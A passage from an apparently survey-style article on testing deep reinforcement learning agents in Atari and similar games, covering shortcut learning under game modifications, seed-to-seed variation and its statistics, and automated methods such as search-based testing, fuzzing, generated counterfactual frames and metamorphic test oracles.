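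How much this matters depends on what counts as a shortcut. In the broad sense used so far, a network relies on a shortcut if its play depends on the exact position of the shields and gets worse when they move by one pixel. Nearly every drop in performance after a harmless change reveals a shortcut in this sense, but it doesn't show what the shortcut is.

The explanation of Pong is more specific. It proposes a link between the ball and the opponent's paddle, and LazyEnemy breaks that link. Few of the other changes isolate one cue in this way. When the cars in Freeway stop, an agent could fail because it has learned the rhythm of the traffic, because it waits for each car to pass, or because its network produces poor actions on unfamiliar input.

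These agents would behave differently, so a record of the chicken's position could help tell them apart. An agent that waits for cars to pass should stop below the first car in its way and stay there. An agent that crosses to a memorised rhythm should keep walking at the usual moments and run into cars that are no longer in their usual places. A confused network might do almost anything. Slowing the traffic in stages would also show whether the agent's play gets worse gradually or collapses when the cars stop completely.

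A control would also be useful, like the one in Breakout where Beylier and colleagues recoloured other areas as well as the bricks. In Freeway, the control might recolour an area of pavement as large as the area the stopped cars affect. If the agent coped with that but failed with stopped cars, general sensitivity to unfamiliar pictures would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

A second objection is that people already know useful things before they start playing, such as that a parked car will not run anyone over and that a ladder leads to another floor. An agent that starts with random network weights and trains only on Freeway has no reason to expect a car to stop. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson, 2020) suggests that people and deep reinforcement learning agents acquire different kinds of knowledge about the same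 game, and identifies object representations as something the agents lack.

This objection affects the explanation for the gap between people and agents more than the result. People may cope with stopped cars because of prior knowledge, but an agent without that knowledge still cannot. Its failure on a road with no cars or only stopped ones counts against the claim that it has learned to cross safely, whatever the cause. The objection is stronger against a comparison of learning ability. Blüml and colleagues titled their paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, but the experiment compares adults who have years of experience with programs that have only ever seen one game.

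The third problem is that the changes have no common scale of difficulty. Moving the shields by one pixel and removing every danger from Kangaroo each count as one variation, so an average gives them equal weight. A different selection of changes could produce a much larger or smaller average drop from the same agents. Human scores rank the changes only by how hard they are for people. Scores from retrained agents give a second ranking, which can differ from the first. In the HackAtari table, Kangaroo without dangers is much easier for people, but PPO cannot learn to score in it at all.

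Delfosse and colleagues respond in *JAXtari* by labelling each modification with its type and expected effect. Visual changes can then be compared with each other, although the labels don't give the size of each change. The wide range of agents also supports Blüml and colleagues against the suggestion that one algorithm or network is to blame, since DQN, PPO and IMPALA learn in quite different ways and all had large drops. All three, however, were trained from scratch on a single unchanging game.

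### Training on varied games

If an unchanging game causes the problem, varying it during training should help. The HackAtari results are somewhat encouraging, since PPO agents trained on the changed game scored close to or above the original score in six of the table's eight rows. This shows that the algorithm can learn those games, but each new agent again trained on only one version, so an agent trained on black cars might fail when the cars are red.

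A proper test would train agents on a mixture of versions and then try them on a change left out of the mixture. Delfosse and colleagues suggest doing this in JAXtari by randomising the graphics and rules across thousands of copies of a game, but they have not tested it. HackAtari can also choose a different maze or part of a level at random after each death.

Scores from Pong illustrate what a mixture might achieve. If half of all training episodes used the normal game and half used LazyEnemy, a policy that played like the PPO agents trained only on the normal game would average

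0.5 × 16.0 + 0.5 × (−12.6) = 1.7

Agents trained on LazyEnemy averaged 18.1 on it. A single policy that played both versions as well as the specialists would average about 17, so training on a mixture of the two would strongly favour policies that don't use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball. Varied training can remove a shortcut only if some of the variation makes the shortcut fail. If the mixture varied only the colours of the paddles, for example, following the opponent would work just as well as before, and training would not discourage it.

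For this reason, training on many versions of a game does not guarantee that an agent will cope with a changed one. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, where the computer-generated levels vary in layout and appearance, but agents still learned to run to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. However, the variation in training does not have to match the test exactly to help. When Witty and colleagues began every Amidar episode with 50 random actions, their agent also did better on boards it could never have reached in training.

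Varying the game also doesn't teach an agent a skill it never discovers. The Kangaroo agents trained without dangers still had to start on different floors to find the joey. Farebrother and colleagues left the game unchanged and used regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They found that it helped DQN learn features that carried over to other modes.

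### Object inputs and sharper pictures

Another approach is to change the agent's input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) compares pixel agents with agents whose input emphasises objects, using HackAtari to change colours, object placement and enemy behaviour. It reports that object-based representations improve generalisation, but notes that robustness across varied settings needs more work. The PPO agents with object masks lost little performance on LazyEnemy, which fits the reported improvement in generalisation.

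*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) studies an input format between a picture and a list of coordinates. An object channel is a grid of zeros and ones that marks where one kind of object is, much like the input in MinAtar. It keeps the spatial layout of the screen, which a list of coordinates gives only indirectly, but discards colour and texture. Recolouring the cars would not change the grid, as long as the program that detects them still recognised them.

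That protection covers only part of the problem. In LazyEnemy, the channel for the opponent's paddle would show it motionless, and an agent that had learned to follow the paddle would still go to the wrong height. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues similarly say of this line of work that better representations can make an agent more robust without revealing which assumptions it has learned.

The small grey pictures that agents usually see may encourage shortcuts. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that sees only a coarse picture may learn to exploit crude visual patterns because the fine details are missing. In Pong, the ball is much smaller than the paddles, so shrinking the picture makes the ball harder to locate but leaves the opponent's paddle easy to see. This may be why agents rely more on the paddle, but nobody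 tested the explanation in these experiments by comparing Pong agents at different resolutions.

Trumpp and colleagues used Procgen's 16 games instead of Atari. They rendered the same scenes at five sizes, from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, without showing any more of the level. They trained all agents with PPO, using five random seeds for each game. In the easier setting, they trained agents on 200 levels, then measured scores over 2,500 episodes drawn from the full range of levels.

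Larger pictures did not help every network equally. The image network that came with IMPALA ends by turning its grid of features into one long list and connecting every item to the next layer. In the narrowest version tested, a picture 64 pixels wide gives an 8 by 8 grid with 64 features at each point. Connecting these to 256 units takes

8 × 8 × 64 × 256 = 1,048,576 weights

At 112 pixels the grid is 14 by 14, and the number of weights rises to about 3.2 million. A variant called Impoola averages each feature over the whole grid first, so it needs only 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights at either size.

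With each network at its best settings, Impoola scored 28% higher than the standard design. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, and saliency maps suggested that policies trained on sharper pictures focused on smaller areas. The 28% reflects both the change of network and the sharper picture, but in the harder setting, higher resolution helped both designs.

These results suggest that low resolution may plausibly contribute to poor generalisation. They do not show that sharper pictures remove shortcuts, because new Procgen levels follow the same rules as the training levels. An agent could see the ball in Pong perfectly and still rely on the opponent's paddle because it is easier to use as a guide. Training HackAtari agents at several resolutions and running them on LazyEnemy would directly test whether resolution affects this reliance.

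### Players that bring knowledge with them

Researchers could use agents built on language models to test whether prior knowledge explains the human advantage. These models have been trained on text about cars, ladders and probably Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using JAXtari to find out whether this knowledge helps when a game changes.

The models must first be able to play the original games. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, on 20 unaltered Atari games. The models received the rules, the current picture, a short history of play and a written message whenever they scored or lost a life. They chose one to ten actions at a time, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game paused while they decided, so slow responses did not count against them. Each model played ten 30-second runs of each game.

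Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the language models, well ahead of random play. Fu and colleagues also tested PPO agents on 16 of the games, each trained specifically for the game it played, and these came first in 14. The language models often misjudged which way an object was moving. When the prompt contained the full game history, they sometimes repeated an old sequence of actions regardless of what the new pictures showed.

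Stronger models were available by the time *AtariBench* appeared, so these rankings may understate what language models can do. A larger limitation here is that the models played every game in its original form. When the cars in Freeway stop, a model that plays badly might lose few points because its score is already low, or it might improve because it no longer has to judge the cars' speed. Running the same models on the stopped-car version, with instructions that do not mention the change, would show which happens. It would also allow a fairer comparison with people, who already know what a parked car is when they start playing.

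## Do agents trained the same way behave the same way?

Many of the behavioural tests described so far used only one or a few agents per algorithm. Training again with a new seed produces a different network, which may not have the habits a test found in the first. Scores vary between training runs too, and Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured by how much in *Let's Play Again*.

### Variation between seeds and between games

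Clary and colleagues trained agents with A2C, ACKTR and PPO on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using ten training seeds for each combination of algorithm and game. Each of the 150 agents then played 100 games without further training. This design distinguishes differences between agents, caused by training, from chance differences between games played by the same agent.

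The PPO agents' scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall. Their mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2, which measures only the uncertainty about the mean. If the standard error comes from all 1,000 games, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 101 points (3.2 × √1000).

The A2C agents averaged 2,425 points on Q\*bert, but few games ended near that score. Individual agents' scores formed two clusters, one on each side of the mean. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the agents' scores, which suggests that some seeds produced better agents than others. An overall average would not show whether scores varied between agents or between games played by the same agent.

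Clary and colleagues also warn against training several agents and reporting only the best one. Suppose ten Breakout agents are equally good, and a researcher tests each on ten games. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 101 points from game to game, its average has a standard error of about 32 points. The highest of the ten averages will typically be about 49 points above the agents' true average, just by luck. Testing the chosen agent again on new games gives a fairer estimate.

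How much a fixed policy's scores vary also matters to anyone who wants to use the policy. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, call a policy's consistency from one run to the next "policy reproducibility", and note that policies with the same average score can differ greatly in it. But two agents can have the same average and spread and still choose different moves.

### Interventional robustness

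Avery and colleagues (2022) compare agents' moves directly in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. A training procedure has high interventional robustness if the agents it produces act very similarly when someone changes the game state. The agents differ only in incidental aspects of training, such as the order of the data or the exploratory actions they took.

To calculate the measure for one changed state, a researcher obtains the action probabilities of N agents in that state. If πᵢ is the policy of agent i and π̄ is the average of all N policies, then

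H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

JSD = H(π̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(πᵢ)

R = 1 − JSD / log₂ N

H is the entropy, which is 0 when a policy always takes the same action and grows as its choices spread out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the agents disagree. It is the entropy of the group's pooled choices minus the average entropy of the individual agents. Its maximum is log₂ N, reached when no two agents take the same action.

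Suppose ten Breakout agents all average 400 points. A researcher removes some bricks and asks each agent whether it would move left, move right or stay still. Each agent always takes the action it values most, so the individual entropies are 0. If four choose left, three right and three stay still, then

JSD = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.571

R = 1 − 1.571 / 3.322 ≈ 0.53

The table compares this with other ways the ten agents could divide.

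| Left | Right | Stay still | R | Chance that two of the agents agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.70 | 44% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.53 | 27% |

Ten agents choosing among three actions cannot have an R below 0.53, so that value means they agree as little as possible. With six actions, the lowest value is 0.24. R can reach 0 only when there are at least as many actions as agents, so values from games with different numbers of actions are hard to compare.

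R also depends on how random the policies are. Ten agents that each choose among the three actions with equal probability have an R of 1, although their moves usually differ. If each agent in the last row chose its favourite action with 80% probability and each of the other two with 10%, R would rise from 0.53 to 0.80, even though every agent's favourite would stay the same.

Avery and colleagues trained ten agents with each of eight algorithms and compared them in 30 states of the three Toybox games, under dozens of interventions. R varied with the algorithm and the amount of training, and high scores did not imply a high R. Agents with equal scores can therefore have different policies in these games too.

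Some disagreements between agents are harmless. When the ball in Breakout is far from the paddle, moving left now or a moment later may make no difference, yet R gives this disagreement the same weight as one that loses a life. Letting the agents play on from the changed state would show which disagreements matter. A high R also doesn't prove that the agents play well, because all ten may have learned the same shortcut.

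### Agreement in ordinary play

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement in 18 simulated control tasks, using ten seeds. Two standard algorithms earned high rewards, but their policies differed widely from seed to seed. On a task that rewards a simulated cheetah for running, one agent began with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump.

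In their remedy, each agent learns two value estimates in parallel. Where the estimates disagree, the method makes the policy more random, so that separate training runs do not commit early to different moves. The randomness falls as the estimates converge. The method reduced the divergence between policies about a hundredfold and, with a well-chosen setting, did not reduce the reward. Because random policies resemble each other anyway, the researchers also compared the agents' actions directly and found that these were more similar too.

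Hussing and colleagues measure agreement in the states that the trained agents visit, whereas Avery and colleagues change the states before measuring it. Agents that agree throughout ordinary play could still disagree when faced with a wall that has an unfamiliar gap.

Agents that behave identically can still need different explanations. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes 100 networks trained with different seeds to imitate the same expert from the same data. Some behaved identically in the task but differed in which input features most affected their decisions. A saliency map of one agent may therefore be a poor guide to another that plays identically.

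### When one agent is enough

Tosch and colleagues name two uses for tests of a single agent. The first is to decide whether to accept that agent before someone uses it. These tests should cover many situations, but testing other agents would not help. The second is to prove that a certain behaviour can occur, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every high-scoring agent.

The claim that PPO agents do not learn to aim for tunnels is about an algorithm, so each trained agent counts as one observation. The 3,240 single-brick trials of one Breakout agent provide a lot of evidence about that agent, but only one observation of the algorithm. Toybox's two Breakout agents favoured different columns, although they also differed in how long they had trained. In Amidar, Tosch and colleagues ranked 30 agents under the four rules for enemy movement, but they used only one A2C agent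 to test the effects of starting enemies close to the player and of disabling jumping.

If all n tested agents fail, a 95% Wilson interval for the share of agents that would pass runs from 0 to

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

| Agents tested, all of which fail | Upper limit on the share that would pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 7% |

An algorithm could therefore produce three failing agents in a row even if most of its agents pass. After ten failures in a row, it is unlikely that most would pass, but a sizeable minority still might.

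### How many seeds a comparison needs

Comparing two algorithms takes more agents when the difference between them is small. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent to find a red ball in a small grid world where they could see only nearby squares. One kind used an LSTM, a network with memory, and the other used a smaller network without memory. Across 30 seeds, the LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the agents without memory succeeded in 58.9%.

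To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / δ²

seeds for each kind of agent, where V is the variance of the difference from one seed to the next. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that a difference of 20 percentage points requires three seeds, 10 points requires 11, and 5 points requires 43. These numbers correspond to a standard deviation of about 11.7 points, so they would change for a behaviour that varied more or less between seeds.

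Comparing agents by pass-or-fail verdicts takes many more seeds. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task by reaching a threshold in two consecutive tests. When the same saved networks played again with new random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM agents. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquired the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation per agent, or 46 with three. A behavioural test should therefore record how often or how quickly an agent succeeds, not just whether it passed.

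More seeds cannot make up for a narrow choice of test situations. For a 95% interval of ±5 points around the difference, 21 seeds were enough if the claim covered only the 64 maps in the test. A claim about new maps would need 178. The same applies to altered game states. Testing 50 agents on one modified Breakout wall shows how they behave with that wall, but a claim about tunnels in general requires tests on other walls.

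### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. For studies limited to three to ten runs per game, they recommend interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each level.

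The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight Breakout agents quickly finish 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 100% of tunnels. The ordinary mean is 25%, which describes none of them well. The interquartile mean is (12 + 14 + 16 + 18) / 4 = 15%, which better describes a typical agent.

But in a behavioural study, the agent that finishes every tunnel may be the most interesting result, because it shows that the algorithm can produce the skill. The interquartile mean leaves that agent out, and it would also leave out a rare failure, such as the ACKTR agent that could hardly play Breakout. With so few agents, a researcher can show every agent's result alongside the average.

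A bootstrap interval estimates how much a summary would change with a new set of agents. The researcher draws eight results at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and calculates the summary again. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. When the results cover several games, Agarwal and colleagues draw separately within each game so that every game keeps the same weight.

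One study used 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games to check how often bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the runs, contained the true value. The intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. If three agents all score zero on a behavioural test, every resample also contains only zeros, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this problem for pass-or-fail results.

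Ten runs may not be enough for a single task. In an example with DQN on a small navigation problem, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that about 20 runs were needed for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate estimate of average performance.

### What recent studies report

Using three training seeds remains common. The HackAtari and JAXtari teams trained three agents per game in several of their experiments. Blüml and colleagues say in one place that their averages cover three trained agents with 30 evaluations each, and elsewhere mention at least three evaluation seeds per agent. An evaluation seed changes the chance events during a test but not the agent, so it cannot show how much agents differ. Blüml and colleagues' general finding rests on performance drops across many games and algorithms, so it is much stronger than any single result, such as IMPALA's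 small drop on LazyEnemy.

Two 2026 papers show how three seeds can mislead:

- *Why2Speak* (2026) measured a behavioural effect in three models trained with the same reward for accuracy. The effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher who had trained only one model could have confidently reported either direction.
- *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from three and 20 seeds. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrow interval, which the next 17 contradicted. Its main results use ten seeds.

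Some studies use far more seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained every version of its method with the same 50 seeds and compared the versions seed by seed. Training ten agents for a behavioural study of one Atari game is now practical. JAXtari takes an average of 32 minutes to train a pixel-based PPO agent, so training ten one after another would take a little over five hours.

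Running more seeds helps show whether an effect is real, but not what causes it. In Reveron-Fonseca's first experiment, the LSTM agent beat the agent without memory on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. Most of this advantage came from keeping track of time, though the result had looked like strong evidence that remembering the maze helped. Reveron-Fonseca found this by training agents without memory whose network was as large as the LSTM, and giving some of them the current time step as an extra input. On new maps, these agents succeeded in 91.7% of episodes with the time step and 65.1% without it, compared with 95.0% for the LSTM agents. Keeping track of time was useful because each episode stopped after 32 steps and the reward shrank with every step.

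## Letting a program find the revealing situations

Testing more agents makes a result more reliable, but someone still has to think of the test. Tosch and colleagues thought of disabling the jump button in Amidar only after looking through the agent's games. A program can try far more situations than a person, provided it can recognise an interesting one. It can search for states where the agent is close to failing, pictures that produce a chosen response in the agent's network, or pairs of games whose outcomes contradict each other.

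### Near-misses in Super Mario Bros.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) tests agents on Super Mario Bros., where the player runs right, avoiding gaps and enemies. The testing program first completes the level itself by depth-first search. It adds actions until Mario dies, then backs up to the last state with an untried action and continues. Once it reaches the end of the level, the actions it did not undo form a reference run.

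Suppose action a leads from state 1 to state 2, and everything the program tries from state 2 ends in death. The program returns to state 1, tries action b and completes the level. State 1 is then a boundary state, where the player can still survive but one wrong action makes death certain. The reference run shows that survival was possible, so an agent that dies there has made an avoidable mistake.

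If the game is partly random, the program has to repeat each action to see its possible results. To observe a result of probability p with confidence c, it needs

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22.

To test an agent, the program replays the reference run up to a boundary state, then gives the agent control for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. In other tests, the program hands over control slightly earlier or later, or first tries every combination of a few actions.

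Tappler and colleagues tested agents trained with a version of DQN for 80,000 episodes. An agent that could only run right or jump right failed about 10% of the basic boundary tests, while one with more actions failed about 38%. Having fewer actions also leaves fewer ways to make a mistake, so the gap does not show that the first agent had learned to handle the dangers better. Agents failed least at the early boundary states, which they meet most often in training. At the third and fourth boundary states, giving the agent control slightly earlier or later revealed failures that the test at the exact boundary had missed.

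The researchers also tried to make agents safer by giving rewards for progress less often, so that the penalty for dying would count for more. In all but one comparison, these agents died more often than those with the usual rewards. But testing each boundary state separately revealed an improvement that the average did not show. The agent with the most actions survived at the twelfth state, where its counterpart with the usual rewards had failed.

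### Mutating recorded play

Fuzzing is a method of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. Tappler and colleagues used it to create varied starting points for their agents. Beginning with the reference run, their program inserted, removed, changed or appended actions, and sometimes joined parts of two sequences. It produced 50 generations of 50 sequences and ranked each by

F = 2C + 1.5R + (1 − N)

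C is the number of states the sequence visits that no earlier generation reached, R is its positive reward, and N is its penalties. Each is divided by its highest value in the current generation. A sequence with C = 0.75, R = 0.8 and N = 0.5 scores 3.2. The large weight on C favours sequences that reach new parts of the level over ones that finish it efficiently.

The program kept the best sequence from each generation. It then replayed the first 20 steps of a sequence, then the first 40, and so on, letting the agent take over each time. The agent's total reward could be compared with the reward from continuing the sequence. From the early handover points, only the well-trained agent with two actions did better than the sequences. The fuzzing took a few hours on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a cluster.

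From each starting point, a player could have earned at least as much as the sequence yielded. This does not make the sequences a better way to play, since they ignore the screen, as the Brute does.

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) used fuzzing to alter the initial situation instead of the actions, with a statistical model of the states already seen to guide the search towards new ones. This guidance may not be worth using, because *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which simpler rules often worked better.

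Kang and colleagues compared an updated MDPFuzz with four other fuzzers and random testing, giving each 12 hours per task. With a simulated two-legged robot, MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes, random testing 8,026 and the weakest fuzzer 97. But the researchers counted two crashes as different if the starting state or the path differed at all. In a driving simulator, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, 291 on average, but these fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, while the 157 found by random testing fell into about six.

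The groups are more useful than the total for explaining a policy. In one group of crashes, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards. In another, it leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards. Each group suggests a weakness that a researcher can test directly.

### Generating critical and hopeless frames

Search and fuzzing find situations by playing the game. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a method that generates pictures instead. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal trained a network to compress 10,000 frames of an agent's play into short codes and rebuild the frames from them. Such networks tend to lose small objects, so they gave more weight to pixels salient to the agent. They also penalised rebuilt frames that changed the agent's output.

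The program then adjusts a code until the resulting picture has the property the researcher wants. For a critical situation, it increases the gap

max q(s, a) − min q(s, a)

where both the maximum and the minimum are taken over the actions a. If the agent values going up at 9, staying still at 4 and going down at 1, the gap is 8. For a hopeless situation, the program lowers the highest action value, so that the agent expects little reward whatever it does. In practice, it uses smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, which let it calculate how to change the code.

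This method helped reveal that the Seaquest agent mentioned earlier had not learned to surface for air. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues generated pictures in which the agent gave that action a high value. Many showed an almost empty oxygen meter regardless of the action, although going up is the only sensible move when air is short. This made them suspect the flaw. They acknowledge that someone could have found it in the 10,000 training frames, but looking at a handful of generated pictures was much easier.

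Researchers trained an agent in a driving simulator among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. They then generated 16 scenes in which the agent predicted little reward. The scenes featured other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. This suggested that the agent ignored pedestrians, but 16 scenes are weak evidence, so the researchers tested it among pedestrians who crossed without looking, and the car ran into them.

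To check the generator, the team let agents play from rebuilt frames. In Pong, agents scored 14 on average with both real and rebuilt frames, but −8 when an ordinary network rebuilt them. In Q*bert, the average score dropped from 64 with real frames to 31 with rebuilt ones, even with the improved method. An agent's odd response to a generated Q*bert frame might therefore be caused by errors in the frame.

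### The smallest change that alters a move

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, start with a real frame and look for a similar one in which the agent would act differently. Their method has three parts:

1. An encoder compresses the frame while removing information about which action the agent prefers.
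2. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from this compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to draw whatever the encoder removed.
3. A search finds a small change to the agent's internal representation that favours another action. The generator draws a new frame using the resulting probabilities.

If z₀ is a compressed version of the agent's internal representation and a′ is the desired action, the search looks for the z that minimises

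‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely.

Olson and colleagues tested whether the pictures help people. They trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal average scores, but masked part of the screen for one so that it could not see its own ship. Sixty people without expertise in machine learning watched both agents play and tried to pick the flawed one. They then studied ten frames from each agent, paired with counterfactual frames, and answered again.

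Half of the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw real ones. To choose each real frame, the program searched 25 million stored steps for the closest match in which the agent acted differently.

| Counterfactual frames | Correct after videos | Correct after explanations | Also named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Nearest real | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

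In the generated frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, which revealed the flaw. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, such as having far more or fewer aliens, so people could not tell which difference mattered. The drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance, but the real frames clearly did not help as much as the generated ones.

The 90% success rate reflects the whole procedure, in which the researchers tuned the generator to make more visible changes for the flawed agent and showed people a chart of their own earlier answers before asking the final question. In a controllable game, a simpler way to check for this flaw is to move only the ship and see whether the agent's choices ever change.

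A later comparison, which Olson co-wrote, fits these results. In examples from *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues found that both their generator and the earlier one sometimes changed the ship for the normal agent but not for the flawed agent.

While looking for a suitable flaw, Olson and colleagues also made an agent that could not see bullets. It spent most of the game under the shields, so agents that cannot see and dodge shots may learn to take cover, unlike the Toybox agent described earlier. However, hiding the shields from an agent made no difference, because it had learned where they were. The bullet-blind agent may likewise have learned which places on the screen were safe without looking for shields. Moving the shields would show whether it had.

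### Can the game produce these frames?

One of Olson's generated Seaquest frames contains two submarines, although the player only has one. Other errors are less obvious, such as a missing shot in Space Invaders. When 30 people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), generated frames averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two are equally realistic.

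Even a generated frame that looks perfect may not capture the whole situation. The agent chooses its action from four successive frames, but Olson's generator produces only one, so it leaves out the speed of a shot and the time until the next enemy appears. In Rupprecht's work, 73% of generated samples differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. This shows that the samples were new, but not that they were valid, because a nonsensical picture could differ just as much.

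A researcher with access to the game state can test a proposed situation by writing it into the game. If the state can hold only one submarine, the researcher cannot enter a picture with two. If the researcher can enter the situation, the game draws its own frames, fills in the missing speeds and timers from the state, and continues from there. The researcher can then see whether the agent makes the predicted move.

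This shows that the game's rules cover the situation, but the state may still be unreachable in Witty and colleagues' sense. To show that it can be reached in play, a tester needs a sequence of actions that leads there. Tappler's method provides one automatically, because it reaches every test state by playing.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is a way of deciding whether a program's output is correct. When an agent crashes in a game, the tester needs to know whether a better player would have crashed too. For most game states, however, nobody knows the best move or even whether the player can survive, which is called the oracle problem. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) points out that identifying every state where a policy falls short of the best possible play is as hard as finding the best play.

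Unavoidable failures can be common. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that lands a spacecraft on uneven ground. At least half of its failures from the test states were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every crash as a mistake would have counted at least twice as many mistakes as the agent made.

The studies above avoid the problem in different ways. Tappler's reference run proves that a player could survive. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a second, stronger agent succeeds from the same start. Their test may miss some real mistakes, because a situation in which both agents fail might still have a solution.

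Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs are consistent, so it needs neither a solution nor a stronger player. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates factorials. The program's answer for n + 1 must be n + 1 times its answer for n. If it gives 120 for 5 and 700 for 6, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing either factorial.

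### An easier start should not end worse

Eniser and colleagues apply the idea to games by comparing a starting state with an easier one. In their driving game, Highway, the player steers through traffic on a two-lane road. Removing a car ahead cannot make a crash harder to avoid, because the driver can still make the same moves. If the agent crashes more often with the car removed, some of those crashes must be avoidable.

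Let F(s) be the probability that the agent fails from state s, and F\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If t is an easier version of s and the agent fails more often from t, then

F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s) ≤ F(s) < F(t)

The agent therefore does worse from t than the best policy would. Suppose it crashes in 20% of games from s and 50% from t. The best policy would crash in at most 20% of games from t, so the agent's crash rate there is at least 30 percentage points too high.

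The test program collects varied states by taking random walks through the game and keeping states that are far enough from the ones it already has. When the agent fails from one of these states, the program tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of that state with the same random seed. If the agent survives any of them, the original failure was avoidable for that sequence of chance events. The changes have to be small, because an agent that fails in light traffic is unlikely to survive in much heavier traffic.

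Highway is simple enough for the researchers to calculate the right answers. On average, their method identified 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures in the test states. A second version of the method, which compares failure probabilities across different random seeds, found 553.2 of 588.7 faulty states. It estimates each probability from only 50 games, so with up to 500 comparisons per state, a harder version of a state could easily look safer by chance. Fixing the seed avoids this problem, but it can count a move as a failure when the move was sensible on average and happened to turn out badly. In the landing game, though, 98% of the failures found with a fixed seed also passed the comparison of probabilities.

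Blüml and colleagues' easier Atari games rest on a similar principle, but the outcome used to judge the agent must be chosen carefully. In Kangaroo without its monkeys, the agent may score lower only because it can no longer earn points by punching them, so dying sooner would be better evidence of a mistake.

A metamorphic test can also miss serious faults. An agent that never looks for a ladder will fail to reach the joey with or without monkeys, so the two results do not contradict each other. Finding no violations is therefore weak evidence that a policy is sound.

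Researchers have also begun to automate the choice of relations. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* does this for planning problems with formal rules, where a program can work out that everything possible from one state is also possible from another. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) instead applies five hand-written relations to robots that follow verbal instructions. It found that these relations complement ordinary checks of whether the robot finished its task, because they also assess how it performed the task.

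### Learned predictors and language models

Recent methods try to predict which tests will fail before running them. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) concentrates random tests where the task appears difficult, which cut testing effort by more than half compared with ordinary random testing. INDAGO, which *FairTest* (2026) describes, trains a network on situations in which an agent failed during training.

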